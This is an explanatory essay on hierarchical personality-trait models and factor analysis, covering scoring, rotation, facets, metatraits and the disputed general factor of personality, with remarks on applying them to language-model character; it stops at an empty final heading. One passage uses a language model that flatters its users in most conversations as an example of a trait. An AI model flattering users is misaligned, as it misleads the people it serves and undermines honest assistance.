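# Hierarchical Trait Models from Personality Psychology and the Character of Language Models

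## Traits, questionnaires and factor analysis

Personality psychology studies lasting differences in how people behave, think and feel. Its basic unit is the trait, a lasting tendency that people have to different degrees, such as talkativeness or proneness to worry. Psychologists group narrow traits, called facets, such as orderliness, into broad domains. The best-known domains are the Big Five: openness, conscientiousness, extraversion, agreeableness and neuroticism. Many researchers place broader metatraits above the domains, and some put a single general factor above those.

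Language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, also have recognisable manners, and their character may fall into levels in the same way. It is harder to establish why traits occur together. If the more agreeable models also turn out to be the more conscientious ones, a shared mechanism inside the models could be affecting both traits. But the wording of the questionnaire could produce the same pattern, and so could the text from which models learn, if it tends to describe kind people as reliable. Most of the methods for finding such patterns, and most of the known ways of misreading them, come from research on humans.

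### Two readings of a trait

Calling someone arrogant can mean that something in her causes her to act arrogantly, or it can just summarize how she has acted. Buss and Craik (1983), in *The Act Frequency Approach to Personality*, defended a pure version of the summary reading. "Mary is arrogant" means that Mary performed many arrogant acts over some period of observation, relative to a norm for such acts. This can be used to predict her behavior, much as insurers use their tables, but it doesn't explain her behavior. If someone asks why a woman took charge after an accident, "because she is dominant" only classifies the act. Buss and Craik compare this with brittle glass. Shattering displays the brittleness, but the glass's molecular structure explains it. Genes or social roles might similarly explain a dominant person's acts.

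They asked students to think of the most dominant people they knew and write down things those people had done, cut the answers to a list of 100 acts, and asked judges how good an example of dominance each one was. The judges' ratings put "I forbade her to leave the room" in the most typical quarter of the list and "I walked ahead of everybody else" in the least typical. A person's dominance is then the number of such acts they perform over, say, a week.

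Defenders of the causal reading include the philosopher David Armstrong, who identified a disposition with its underlying basis, so that brittleness is a kind of bonding between molecules. *Whole trait theory* (Fleeson and Jayawickreme, 2015) keeps both readings and treats them as two parts of one trait. The descriptive part is the spread of a person's momentary states (how often she is talkative, how often quiet), and the explanatory part is the social and cognitive mechanisms that produce those states. Evidence for the descriptive part does not establish the explanatory part. The Big Five began as a descriptive model. According to *Evolutionary and differential psychology*, a review of how those two branches of psychology fit together, the founders of the five-factor model had few or no explanatory aims.

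On the summary reading, a language model that flatters its users in most conversations has the trait of flattery, and we can say so without examining the model's internals. Claims about a shared mechanism belong to the causal reading and need more evidence.

### How a questionnaire scores a trait

Tallying acts is slow, so most researchers ask people about themselves. A typical questionnaire lists short statements, called items, and the respondent rates each from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree). "I get stressed out easily" is a forward-keyed item for neuroticism because agreement indicates more of the trait, and "I keep my cool" is reverse-keyed because agreement indicates less. The scorer subtracts each reverse-keyed answer from 6, then averages the results with the forward-keyed answers. Someone who answers 4 to the first item and 2 to the second therefore has a neuroticism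 score of 4, the average of 4 and 4.

Reverse keying protects against response bias, the tendency to answer toward one end of the scale whatever the item says. A respondent who answers 5 to everything scores 5 and 1 on these two items, which average to 3, the middle of the scale. With two forward-keyed items, the average would be 5, the maximum. Reverse keying does not correct for social desirability, the tendency to give answers that make one look good. A person who wants to seem calm will disagree with the first item and agree with the second, and so get a consistently low score.

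Reverse-keyed items also have drawbacks. Stefana, Damiani and colleagues (2025), in *Psychological, psychiatric, and behavioral sciences measurement scales*, advise using them sparingly because they confuse some respondents, especially when the item is reversed only by adding a "not", and because they separate high scorers from low scorers less well.

### The factor model

A questionnaire of 100 items yields 4,950 correlations between pairs of items, far too many to read one by one. Factor analysis tries to account for them with a few unobserved variables, the factors. Charles Spearman devised it early in the twentieth century to explain why people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. In symbols the model is

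x = Λf + ε

Here x is the list of one person's item scores, each in standard deviations from the average, and f is the list of that person's positions on the factors. Λ (lambda) is a table of loadings with a row for each item and a column for each factor; a loading gives the strength of the relation between the item and the factor. What remains, ε (epsilon), is specific to each item and includes plain error. The model assumes that these specific parts correlate neither with the factors nor with one another, so whatever two items have in common must come through the factors. As Beauducel and Hilger (2023), in *Robust oblique Target-rotation for small samples*, set out, it follows that the correlations between items have the form

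Σ = ΛΦΛ′ + Ψ

where Φ (phi) holds the correlations between the factors, Λ′ is Λ with its rows and columns swapped, and Ψ (psi) holds the variances of the specific parts.

Suppose a questionnaire has four items, two about extraversion ("I start conversations", "I talk to many people at parties") and two about agreeableness ("I sympathise with others", "I make time for people"). Suppose also that the two items for each trait correlate .64 with each other, and that each extraversion item correlates .16 with each agreeableness item.

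A single factor fits the correlations in the example badly. If one factor accounted for them, the correlation between any two items would be the product of their loadings. Multiplying the correlation of items 1 and 2 by that of items 3 and 4 would then give the product of all four loadings, and so would multiplying the correlation of items 1 and 3 by that of items 2 and 4. The two results should therefore be equal, but the first is .41 and the second is .03.

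Two factors reproduce these correlations if each item loads .8 on its own factor and zero on the other, and the two factors correlate .25. Items that share a factor then correlate .8 × .8 = .64, and items on different factors correlate .8 × .25 × .8 = .16. Someone one standard deviation above average on the extraversion factor should score, on average, .8 of a standard deviation above average on "I start conversations".

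### Rotation

Infinitely many other solutions fit the four items equally well. For any invertible matrix T, the product Λf equals (ΛT)(T⁻¹f), so an analyst can replace the loadings Λ and factors f with ΛT and T⁻¹f without changing any predicted correlation. Choosing among these equivalent solutions is called rotation. Here are three two-factor solutions for the example.

| Item | Oblique (factors correlate .25) | Orthogonal (factors uncorrelated) | Unrotated (factors uncorrelated) |
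|---|---|---|---|
| I start conversations | .80, 0 | .79, .10 | .63, .49 |
| I talk to many people at parties | .80, 0 | .79, .10 | .63, .49 |
| I sympathise with others | 0, .80 | .10, .79 | .63, −.49 |
| I make time for people | 0, .80 | .10, .79 | .63, −.49 |

The unrotated column shows the factors as a computer commonly extracts them. All four items load on the first factor, while the extraversion and agreeableness items load on the second with opposite signs. Two items of the same kind therefore correlate at .63² + .49² = .64, and a mixed pair at .63² − .49² = .16. A reader who saw only this column might report a general factor combining sociability and niceness. A reader of the oblique column would report two traits that overlap a little. The data do not favour either interpretation.

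The difference between orthogonal and oblique rotation can be shown on a flat sheet. Each item is an arrow of length .8, and the cosine of the angle between two arrows reflects how much the items share. The extraversion arrows lie on top of each other, as do the agreeableness arrows, and about 76 degrees separate the two bundles. The factors are the axes of the sheet, and the correlation between two factors is the cosine of the angle between their axes. An orthogonal rotation turns the axes together and keeps them at a right angle, whose cosine is zero, so the factors are uncorrelated whatever the data are like. Right-angled axes cannot run through both bundles, so the overlap between the traits appears as the small cross-loadings of .10. An oblique rotation lets the angle between the axes change, so each axis can run through its bundle, and the overlap appears as a correlation of .25 between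 the factors.

Analysts usually choose between rotations by looking for simple structure, in which each item loads on as few factors as possible. In the strictest version, which *Algebraic Approach for Orthomax Rotations* (2025) calls perfect simple structure, each item has at most one nonzero loading. The oblique column meets that standard, and the orthogonal column narrowly misses it. Stefana and colleagues recommend oblique rotation when theory gives no reason to expect uncorrelated factors, because psychological traits usually overlap and an oblique method will still return uncorrelated factors if the data contain them. The preference for simplicity concerns how to describe the data, and a simpler table of loadings is not by itself evidence about causes.

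Even among oblique methods, the choice of rotation affects the estimated correlations between factors. Beauducel and Hilger analyzed 19,700 people's answers to 20 Big Five items, rotating the same five factors with a conventional method and a new one of their own. The loadings hardly differed, but the correlation between extraversion and agreeableness was .20 with the conventional method and .35 with the new one. The correlation between extraversion and neuroticism was −.20 with the conventional method and −.31 with the new one. In simulations with a true correlation of .50 between factors, the conventional method gave estimates well below .50 when samples were small and loadings modest, and with twelve factors its average estimate was zero. The new method's estimates were also too low, but by less.

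To look for any level above the domains, an analyst runs a factor analysis on these correlations, treating Φ as a new correlation table. In the four-item example, a higher factor on which both lower factors load .5 would account for their correlation of .25 (.5 × .5). With only two lower factors, the loadings are not unique, and .8 and .31 would fit about as well. If the lower factors are uncorrelated, a higher factor has nothing to explain. An orthogonal rotation forces them to be uncorrelated, so it rules out a higher level regardless of the data.

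A correlation between factors can also arise without any link between the traits. Suppose extraversion and agreeableness were unrelated, each loading .69 on its own two items, and suppose respondents also differed in their readiness to agree with things, a habit that loads .40 on all four items. Items for the same trait would correlate .69² + .40² = .64, and mixed pairs .40² = .16. These are the correlations in the example, so no analysis of these four items could distinguish this explanation from a real link between the traits. Reverse-keying one item for each trait could, because the habit of agreeing would then raise two of the mixed correlations and lower the other two, and on average these effects would cancel. However, Stefana and colleagues note that negatively worded items sometimes form a separate factor because of their wording alone, so that a single trait looks like two.

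### Reliability, invariance and congruence

Reliability is the degree to which scores are free of random error. Cronbach's alpha estimates it as kr / (1 + (k − 1)r), where k is the number of items and r is their average correlation. Stefana and colleagues treat .70 as adequate and .80 as good, but warn that alpha assumes a single factor. For example, the four items above have an alpha of .65 when scored as one scale, and eight items of the same two kinds would have an alpha of .82, although they would still measure two traits.

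A questionnaire has measurement invariance across two populations if people with the same level of a trait give the same answers on average, whichever population they come from. Researchers test this in stages. They check whether the same items group together in both populations, then whether the loadings are equal, and then whether the items' intercepts (the expected answers at a given level of the trait) are equal. Comparing the populations' average scores requires the intercepts to be equal too.

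Tucker's congruence coefficient measures how similar two factors are by taking the cosine similarity of their loadings. It is the sum of the products of each item's two loadings, divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squared loadings. Lovik, Nassiri and colleagues (2020), in *A Modified Tucker’s Congruence Coefficient for Factor Matching*, report that researchers generally agree that a value below .80 means the factors are different, but don't agree on how far above .80 the value must be for two factors to count as the same.

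By this measure, the first oblique factor in the table and the first unrotated one have a congruence of .71, so they would count as different factors even though they come from the same data. Lovik and colleagues point out that the coefficient between two analysts' factors becomes extremely low if one analyst reverses the scores on reverse-keyed items and the other forgets to, even though both have found the same structure.

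### From the dictionary to the Big Five

Factor analysis can only organise the items researchers put into it, so psychologists needed a list of traits that did not depend on one theorist's taste. The lexical approach takes the list from the dictionary, on the assumption that people coin words for the differences between them that matter most. Francis Galton suggested sampling language for this purpose in 1884. In 1936 Gordon Allport and Henry Odbert drew some 4,500 adjectives for observable and fairly permanent traits from an English dictionary, and in the 1940s Raymond Cattell merged near-synonyms to reach a set of 35 terms, small enough to analyse by hand. Ernest Tupes and Raymond Christal, working for the US Air Force in the 1950s, had officers rate one another on Cattell's terms and found five factors. Warren Norman replicated them in 1963, and Lewis Goldberg named them the "Big Five"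 in 1981. Paul Costa and Robert McCrae found nearly the same five using questionnaires, starting with neuroticism, extraversion and openness and adding the other two later. The Big Five began as a finding about which words people apply to the same person. For example, people who call someone "hard-working" will probably also call them "prepared", and seldom "messy".

### Language models in brief

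A language model is a neural network that takes in text and predicts how it continues. Its weights are the numbers, often many billions of them, that training adjusts and that normally stay fixed while the model is in use. Training on a very large body of text produces a base model, which can continue many kinds of text, such as a sermon or a quarrel. Post-training then shapes it into an assistant, using example conversations and feedback on the model's answers. The prompt is the text a model receives on a given occasion, including any instructions from the company that deploys it. A persona is a character that the model enacts, whether set by a prompt or by training. As the model processes a prompt, each layer of the network computes a long list of intermediate numbers, called activations, which depend on the text.

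## The levels of the human trait hierarchy

A person high in conscientiousness may be hard-working and punctual but less tidy, so psychologists have looked for narrower traits within each domain. They have also looked for broader traits above the domains, because the domains correlate with one another. The table lists the levels they have proposed, using conscientiousness as the example.

| Level | Number of traits | Example |
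|---|---|---|
| Metatraits | 2 | Stability |
| Domains | 5 or 6 | Conscientiousness |
| Aspects | 10 | Industriousness, orderliness |
| Facets | 15, 30 or more | Organization, productiveness, responsibility |
| Nuances | Possibly hundreds | Checking one's work for mistakes |

Researchers arrived at these levels by different methods, and the evidence for some is much better than for others.

### Nuances

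A nuance is the lasting tendency that a single item measures beyond its facet and domain. In the factor model, it is part of the item's remainder, ε, which also contains error. To show that nuances exist, researchers must find something in ε that error could not produce.

In *Nuanced HEXACO*, Henry, Baker and colleagues (2024) tested whether single questionnaire items measure trait differences that facets miss. They used samples from six countries, totaling 10,958 people, and a questionnaire that measures the six domains of the HEXACO model. For each item, they predicted people's answers from all the facet scores, leaving the item out of its own facet, and kept the part they could not predict. The median correlation for this remainder was .10 between self-ratings and ratings by someone who knew the person, and .39 between two occasions two years apart. In comparisons of identical and fraternal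 twins, genes accounted for a median of 16% of its variance. For the full item scores, the figures were .30, .57 and 30%. An earlier meta-analysis of a Big Five questionnaire had found almost the same agreement between raters (.12) and heritability (14%) for the remainders.

Older people agreed less with the conscientiousness item "I often check my work over repeatedly to find any mistakes" (r = −.17), and the correlation was still −.11 after Henry and colleagues removed everything the item shared with the facets. A score for conscientiousness, or even for one of its facets, would not show this age difference. Still, an agreement of .10 between raters is low. Correcting for the unreliability of single items raises it to .25, which is enough to show that nuances exist but not enough to measure one well with a single question.

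### Facets

The best-known facets are those of the NEO PI-R, a 240-item questionnaire by Paul Costa and Robert McCrae. It divides each domain into six facets of eight items each. The conscientiousness facets are competence, order, dutifulness, achievement striving, self-discipline and deliberation. *Assessing the Structure of the Five Factor Model of Personality*, a study of a free questionnaire with the same 30-facet layout, explains that users want facet scores because a high score for extraversion could mean that someone is sociable, happy, energetic or dominant.

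Costa and McCrae chose their facets by reviewing the literature. DeYoung, Quilty and Peterson object in *Between Facets and Domains* (2007) that facets chosen this way are not guaranteed to cover a domain thoroughly.

Soto and John, in *The Next Big Five Inventory (BFI-2)*, chose three facets per domain, measured with 60 items in total, half of them reverse-keyed. For each domain they first picked a facet that was central to it and nearly independent of the other four domains, then added two more. *New wine in an old bottle*, a study of conscientiousness and grit, reports that they chose organization as the central facet of conscientiousness, then added productiveness and responsibility. These three facets correlated between .52 and .60 in an Internet sample of 1,000 people and between .50 and .58 among 470 students, so organized people are usually productive too, though with many exceptions.

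Soto and John also ran confirmatory factor analyses, in which the analyst specifies beforehand which items load on which factors and checks how well the model reproduces the correlations among items. They measured fit with the comparative fit index, which is 1 for a perfect fit and near 0 for a model that fits no better than one that treats the items as unrelated. Researchers commonly look for at least .90. Models with a single factor for a domain's 12 items reached .805 at best. Models with three facet factors and a factor for the habit of agreeing with items reached at least .93 in every domain.

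This is good evidence that each domain has parts, but not that it has exactly three, since Soto and John selected the items to measure three. Other questionnaires divide personality into 25, 30 or 38 facets, and Henry and colleagues mention a proposal for 70. In 2005, Brent Roberts and colleagues found six factors in conscientiousness scales from seven inventories. DeYoung and colleagues think that the additional factors are blends of conscientiousness with other domains. "Virtue", for example, drew on scales that do not belong mainly to conscientiousness.

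### Aspects

DeYoung and colleagues looked for a level between facets and domains. A twin study had suggested that two genetic factors underlie the six NEO PI-R facets of each domain. They used data from 481 adults in Oregon who had completed the NEO PI-R and an inventory with 45 further facets, for a total of 15 facets per domain. They then factor-analyzed each domain separately with an oblique rotation.

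To decide how many factors to keep, they used a procedure that removes components from the data one at a time and tracks the average squared correlation left among the facets. This average falls while the components capture something common to many facets, and rises once they capture only peculiarities of a few. In four of the domains, it was lowest after two components. In extraversion, it was lowest after three, or after two if they left out the excitement-seeking facet. The correlation between the two aspects of a domain ranged from .51 (intellect and openness) to .64 (industriousness and orderliness, the two aspects of conscientiousness). The NEO PI-R facet of self-discipline is more strongly associated with industriousness (.83) than with orderliness (.55), while the facet of order is more strongly associated with orderliness (.79) than with industriousness (.61).

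The case for two aspects is weaker for conscientiousness than for the other domains. The decision to keep a second component was based on a drop of only .001 in the average squared correlation, from .035 to .034. For openness, the second component lowered it from .051 to .027. Roberts and colleagues found nearly identical industriousness and order factors using more inventories, but in the same group of people.

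DeYoung and colleagues then wrote a 100-item questionnaire for the ten aspects and tested it on 480 Canadian students. When choosing items, they dropped those that correlated about equally with both aspects of a domain, including "Get stressed out easily", a very typical neuroticism item. The finished scales therefore separate the aspects more sharply than a random selection of neuroticism or conscientiousness items would.

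### Five domains or six

The domains have the clearest statistical support of any level. When DeYoung and colleagues analyzed all 75 facets together, the first five components accounted for as much variance as 15.2, 10.5, 8.6, 6.2 and 5.0 facets, while the sixth accounted for only 1.7. Together, these five covered about 61% of the total variance, and 72 of the 75 facets loaded most strongly on the expected domain. Other people can also see the domains. In Soto and John's sample of 184 students whom a peer also rated, correlations between self-ratings and peer ratings ranged from .42 for openness to .69 for extraversion, with conscientiousness at .53.

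But the developers of both inventories had written their facets to cover five domains, so a sixth had little chance of appearing. Michael Ashton and Kibeom Lee returned to the dictionary studies, now available for many languages, and argued that they support six domains. Their HEXACO model adds honesty-humility, which covers sincerity, fairness, modesty and a lack of greed, and changes which traits belong to agreeableness and neuroticism.

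Neither five-factor nor six-factor structures replicate especially well. *Recurrent Personality Dimensions in Inclusive Lexical Studies* reports that matched factors from pairs of dictionary studies had a mean congruence of about .75 for six-factor structures, and that earlier comparisons of five-factor structures gave about the same figure. Both averages fall short of the usual threshold of .80. The paper concludes that six factors are about as robust as five and capture more.

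DeYoung and colleagues would keep five domains and place honesty-humility one level lower. In their analysis, two NEO PI-R facets that are good markers of honesty-humility, straightforwardness and modesty, belonged to politeness, one of the two aspects of agreeableness. Politeness correlated .54 with compassion, the other aspect. Convention partly determines whether two traits that overlap this much count as separate domains or as aspects of one.

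### Metatraits

John Digman (1997) examined the correlations between Big Five scores in 14 data sets and concluded that two higher factors explain them. He called the factors alpha (agreeableness, conscientiousness and low neuroticism) and beta (extraversion and openness). Colin DeYoung renamed them stability and plasticity and proposed a biological basis for each.

In Soto and John's Internet sample, conscientiousness correlated .28 with agreeableness and −.30 with neuroticism, and agreeableness correlated −.29 with neuroticism, as stability predicts. The evidence for plasticity is weaker. Its two domains, extraversion and openness, correlated .20. The six pairs that combine a stability domain with a plasticity domain had an average correlation of .15 with neuroticism reversed, but they include the strongest correlation among all ten pairs, −.34 between extraversion and neuroticism. In the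 student sample, these six pairs averaged .20, almost the same as the .21 between extraversion and openness.

The two-factor model also did poorly when *Higher-Order Factors of the Big Five Model of Personality* applied it to Digman's own 14 correlation tables. In almost all of them, the model fitted badly, gave improper solutions (impossible estimates, such as a negative variance), or both. This may be partly because the model has so few domains. Plasticity has only two, and their loadings cannot be determined unless plasticity correlates with stability. When that correlation is close to zero, the estimates become erratic even if the model is true.

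Another worry is that people who like someone rate all that person's good qualities too highly, which would make the domains correlate. DeYoung addressed this in 2006 by having several people describe each participant and analyzing only what they agreed on. The two metatraits still appeared. The critical blog post *When personality psychologists are high* (Replication Index, 2019) cites the same study as evidence that the purely evaluative part of the ratings is rater bias. Both can be true, because removing the bias weakens a single good-to-bad factor above the metatraits more than it weakens the metatraits.

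In *Anankastia or Psychoticism*, Strus, Łakuta and Cieciuch (2021) arrange the metatraits in a circle instead of a hierarchy. They place stability and plasticity at right angles, with other broad traits around them. Self-restraint, for instance, combines high stability with low plasticity, and they give it the same rank as stability.

### How much a higher level explains

In a second-order model, the higher factor affects facets only through the domains. Suppose organization loads .7 on conscientiousness and conscientiousness loads .5 on stability. Organization then loads .7 × .5 = .35 on stability. The square of a loading gives the share of variance explained, so stability explains .35², or about 12%, of the variance in organization. Conscientiousness explains .7², or 49%, which includes the 12% from stability. The other 37% comes from the part of conscientiousness unrelated to stability.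 The remaining 51% is specific to organization or error.

The effect shrinks with every level. An item that loads .7 on organization would load .7 × .35 = .25 on stability, so stability would explain 6% of the variance in answers to it. Knowing someone's stability would therefore help little in guessing whether they tidy their desk, even if stability were a real cause of tidiness.

In a bifactor model, every facet loads directly on the general factor and also on a group factor for its domain. The group factors are usually uncorrelated with the general factor and with one another. The group factor for conscientiousness is then what its facets share apart from the general factor, so it is narrower than conscientiousness in the ordinary sense.

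The second-order model also constrains the loadings more than the bifactor model does. In the second-order example, every facet of conscientiousness must load half as strongly on stability as it does on conscientiousness. A bifactor model has no such rule, so responsibility could load .5 on the general factor and organization only .1. Because the standard second-order model is a special case of the bifactor model, the bifactor model will always fit at least as well, and a slightly better fit is weak evidence for it.

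A general factor in a bifactor model does not have to be a trait. Soto and John used one to represent people's tendency to agree with items. Every item in a domain loaded equally on this factor, regardless of how the item was keyed, and also loaded on a factor for its content.

### Traits that belong to more than one domain

Most trait words do not fit a simple hierarchy, in which each narrow trait belongs to only one broader trait. The 45 additional facets that DeYoung and colleagues used come from a model in which nearly every trait adjective is a blend of two domains, and 40 of the 45 are defined by two domains. Some NEO PI-R facets are also blends. Assertiveness, officially part of extraversion, loaded .50 on extraversion and .56 on conscientiousness. Trust, officially part of agreeableness, loaded .43 on agreeableness and −.52 on neuroticism. Revelle (2023) sums up the problem in *The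 seductive beauty of latent variables*: "Lower level scales do not nest nicely in higher order scales."

Blends can create correlations between domains. Interpersonal warmth, for example, reflects both extraversion and agreeableness, so a questionnaire that assigns it to either domain will make the two correlate. In the dispute about metatraits, proponents of both the five-factor model and HEXACO have argued that blends explain the correlations between domains and that no higher factor is needed.

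Soto and John's facet correlations fit this argument rather well. Responsibility correlated .30 with compassion, .37 with respectfulness and .20 with trust, the three facets of agreeableness. Organization correlated only .09, .20 and .06 with them. Organization has the higher loading on conscientiousness (.85 against .78), so its correlations should have been slightly higher than responsibility's if conscientiousness and agreeableness were connected only through stability. The connection between conscientiousness and extraversion is just as uneven. Productiveness correlated .31 with assertiveness and .35 with energy level, while organization correlated .16 and .13.

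Blends also help to explain why confirmatory models of personality questionnaires often fit badly. The usual model sets every loading outside an item's own domain to zero. In Soto and John's Internet sample, those loadings averaged .10 in absolute value, compared with .62 for the intended ones. Each is negligible on its own, but there are 240 of them and most are not zero, so the errors add up. Kretzschmar, Spengler and colleagues (2018), in *The Relation of Personality and Intelligence*, call the NEO PI-R's record in confirmatory tests unsatisfying, though they rate its reliability and validity as good in other respects.

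The Big Five summarize well which traits tend to occur together, despite many small exceptions. The exceptions are a bigger problem for the idea that each domain is one cause with its own set of effects. Few researchers have tested a full hierarchy, with factors for the facets and higher-level factors for the domains. Replication Index cites Soto and John's analysis as one of these rare tests and considers the fit reasonably good.

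### The top-down method

All the methods so far build upward from items or facets. Goldberg (2006), in *Doing it all Bass-Ackwards*, proposed working from the top down. The analyst extracts one factor from the whole set of items, then starts again and extracts two, then three, and so on, rotating each solution so that its factors are uncorrelated. The analyst then scores each person on every factor and correlates the scores from each solution with those from the next. The results are drawn like a family tree, with one row per solution and lines joining strongly correlated factors. A factor may pass almost unchanged from one row to the next, or appear to split in two.

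Such a tree rearranges information that was already in the correlations between items, and it does not show that the single factor at the top produces the two below it. According to the documentation for *bassAckward*, Revelle's program for the method, the factors in every row are factors of the original items, not of the factors in the row beneath. Waller showed in *A general method for computing hierarchical component structures by Goldberg's Bass-Ackwards method* that the end result follows from simple matrix equations.

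A top-down tree can show high correlations with its first factor even when the traits below it are almost unrelated. In the previous section's example of four items about extraversion and agreeableness, the two traits correlated .25. The first factor lies halfway between the two rotated factors, at 45 degrees to each, so it correlates .71 (the cosine of 45 degrees) with both. If the two traits had correlated only .01, the first factor would still lie halfway between them, and the tree would still show two correlations of .71. In a second-order analysis with equal loadings, by contrast, the loadings on the higher factor would fall from .5 to .1.

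Replication Index's *Goldberg’s Fake Hierarchical Factor Analysis* calls the method misleading and blames it for displacing proper hierarchical models. The criticism is fair when researchers treat the lines between factors as effects of higher traits on lower ones, but too harsh when they only want to see how a five-factor solution relates to one with two or six, which is useful when they disagree about the number of factors.

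Later work has improved how the method describes the trait hierarchy. *Improving hierarchical models of individual differences* (2024) correlates factors across all rows and removes those that repeat a factor from another row. Correlations between neighboring rows alone cannot reveal such repetition over several rows, according to the documentation of ackwards, a software package for these analyses. To decide how far down the hierarchy to go, according to the same documentation, Goldberg and others split a sample in half, analyzed the halves separately and kept only solutions whose factors matched above .90. Passing this test shows that a factor is stable and not noise, but it doesn't show what produces the factor.

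### Broad and narrow traits in prediction

Even if the levels are only descriptions, anyone using them to predict behavior has to choose one. Broad traits are relevant to many outcomes, and their scores are more reliable because they average more items, but narrow traits can match a particular outcome more closely. Psychologists call this the bandwidth-fidelity trade-off.

Soto and John compared the levels on 20 outcomes, some self-reported and some reported by peers. On average, the five BFI-2 domains explained 27% of the variance in an outcome, and the 15 facets explained 33%. Some gain was certain because each domain score is an average of three facet scores, so a regression on the facets can always reproduce it. But adding the facets to the domains improved prediction by a statistically significant amount for 14 of the 20 outcomes. Hedonistic behavior, for example, was associated with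 low conscientiousness, especially low productiveness and low responsibility.

Nuances can predict more accurately than either facets or domains. Henry and colleagues cite a study in which the items of a HEXACO questionnaire predicted people's age twice as accurately as the domains did, and 39% more accurately than the facets.

A broad trait score predicts an outcome worst when only one of its facets is relevant. In a study that Kretzschmar and colleagues review, openness correlated .09 with reasoning ability, while its facet of openness to ideas correlated .20 and its other facets less than .10. Averaging the six facets diluted the correlation of the relevant one. Combining outcomes can also dilute a correlation. Elsewhere, openness correlated .37 with verbal intelligence and .08 with numerical intelligence, but .29 with a general score that combined these with figural intelligence.

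Narrower measures do not always give higher correlations, however. In a large meta-analysis that Kretzschmar and colleagues also cite, openness correlated .33 with general intelligence and no higher with any specific ability. They expect the highest correlations when predictor and outcome are equally broad, but concede that it is often hard to tell in advance which levels match.

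## The disputed general factor of personality

Some psychologists place a single factor above the two metatraits, stability and plasticity. People high on this general factor of personality are calm, agreeable, conscientious, outgoing and open. Janek Musek coined the term in 2007 and thinks the factor matches the everyday distinction between a good person and a difficult one. In *The General Factor of Personality* (2017), he counted more than 300 articles on the subject.

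People who score toward the desirable end of one Big Five domain tend to score toward the desirable end of the others. Proponents of a general factor of personality argue that a single factor explains these correlations, and that it is a real trait because the correlations reflect how people actually behave. Most of them call the trait social effectiveness, the capacity to get on with others and reach one's goals.

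Musek (2007) found a general factor in all three of his samples, each of which used a different Big Five questionnaire. The magazine *The Psychologist* quotes his view that it unites "positive aspects of conformity (stability) and non-conformity (plasticity)". In *A General Factor of Personality (GFP) from two meta-analyses* (2008), Rushton and Irwing fitted a model with the Big Five at the bottom, the two metatraits above them and one factor at the top. In Digman's data, the general factor explained 45% of what they called the reliable variance. Rushton also proposed that the factor evolved because natural selection made humans more sociable and more ethical, and so favored all the desirable traits together.

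### How strongly the domains correlate

Critics of the general factor mostly accept that Big Five scores correlate. In one data set Musek reports, neuroticism correlated −.44 with agreeableness, −.34 with extraversion and −.30 with conscientiousness. Those three domains correlated about .25 with one another. Openness correlated .23 with extraversion but no more than .10 with any other domain. With neuroticism reverse-scored, the ten correlations average .23.

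Proponents often report a larger-sounding number, the share of variance explained by the first principal component (the weighted sum of the scores with the largest possible variance). *A methodological critique of claims for a general factor of personality* (Revelle and Wilt, 2010) reports shares of 50%, 42% and 45% for Musek's three samples. But even if five scores are uncorrelated, their first component explains 20%. If every pair correlates r, it explains (1 + 4r)/5, so a share of 45% corresponds to an average correlation of only .31.

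The factor's makeup also varies from study to study. In Musek's data, agreeableness loaded .59 on it and openness .16. In *The etiological relationship between the general factors of psychopathology and personality*, Waaktaar, Skaug and Torgersen (2025) extracted it from the self-reports of Norwegian twins aged 12 to 22 and found loadings of .25 for agreeableness and .65 for openness. The congruence between the two factors is .85. That is not very impressive, because any two factors with all-positive loadings will have a fairly high congruence. Some of the difference may be due to age or to the questionnaires. Revelle and Wilt compared five other data sets and found congruences between .79 and .98, whereas the general factors from two sets of ability tests had a congruence of .99.

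Musek replies that the published correlations are too low because the designers of Big Five questionnaires wanted independent domains and threw out many items that loaded on more than one. At least some questionnaires were built this way, including Soto and John's. But the discarded items are blends of two domains, and some critics think that blends are the reason the domains correlate at all.

### How much a general factor explains

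The first principal component can be large even when the general factor is weak. In the earlier four-item example, the higher factor linking extraversion and agreeableness has a loading of .4 on each item, so it explains 16% of each item's variance. The first principal component of the same items explains 49% of their total variance, because it also includes variance shared by items that measure the same trait.

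Revelle and Wilt therefore recommend ωh (omega hierarchical), the share of the variance in people's total scores that comes from the general factor. To calculate it, they add up the loadings on the general factor, square the sum and divide by the variance of the total score. In the example this gives 1.6² / 7.84 = .33. They calculated the same quantities for eight personality data sets from the proponents' papers and for five sets of ability tests, where most psychologists accept a general factor of intelligence.

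| Average | Personality | Ability |
|---|---|---|
| Variance explained by the first component | 42% | 44% |
| Variance in a single score explained by the general factor | 16% | 33% |
| ωh | .38 | .73 |

Personality looks just like ability on the first measure, but its general factor is about half as strong on the other two. The comparison of ωh is a little unfair because ωh rises with the number of tests, and the ability batteries had more of them. This doesn't affect the 16% and 33%.

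Rushton and Irwing's 45% is hard to compare with these figures because their "reliable variance" is variance in the two metatraits. In a later analysis of data from 6,412 people, the general factor explained 54% of the variance in the metatraits but only 16% of the variance in the Big Five scores. Proponents attributed the difference to measurement error. Revelle and Wilt point out that the scores had reliabilities above .80, so most of the variance that the general factor leaves unexplained is real variation in the Big Five.

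Five scores are also too few to determine a general factor. An analyst can estimate only two factors below it, which leaves the loadings on the general factor undetermined. Revelle and Wilt give an example in which three solutions fit the same data equally well, with ωh at .41, .36 and .09. Across 13 samples that Musek lists from several parts of the world, ωh averages .44 if the analysis assumes two lower factors and .60 if it assumes three, although a model with three has more unknowns than five scores can determine. His claim that the general factor of personality is comparable in strength to general intelligence is much easier to defend with the higher figure.

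Questionnaires with more scales avoid this problem, but the factor they yield is not always general. Rushton and Irwing found a general factor above three broad factors in the Guilford-Zimmerman Temperament Survey. Emotional health loaded .99 on it and the other two loaded .18 and .24, so the general factor was nearly the same as emotional health.

Scoring can also create a general factor. Revelle and Wilt took 24 items spread evenly around a circle, so the items measured two unrelated dimensions and each item had an exact opposite. ωh was zero, but it rose to .72 when they reversed the scoring of the 12 items on one side. Which end of a personality trait counts as high is often arbitrary, so an analyst who reverses scales freely can make most correlations positive. However, proponents of the general factor always reverse scales toward the desirable end, and the correlations have been mostly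 positive in study after study, which arbitrary reversals would not produce.

A final difficulty is that someone's score on the general factor of personality is a poor guide to their position on whatever the factor is. In the personality data sets, the questionnaire scores predicted on average 40% of the variance in the general factor. At that level, two different factors could both fit the data but correlate as low as −.20 (twice .40, minus 1). For the ability tests, the minimum correlation is .50.

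Revelle and Wilt's answer to whether a general factor exists is "Not one that is worth talking about," and they think two or three broad factors are more likely. Their calculations are strong evidence that the factor is weak, at least compared with general intelligence. But a weak factor can still have a single cause, and a trait that explained 16% of the variance in every domain would be of some interest.

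### Three explanations

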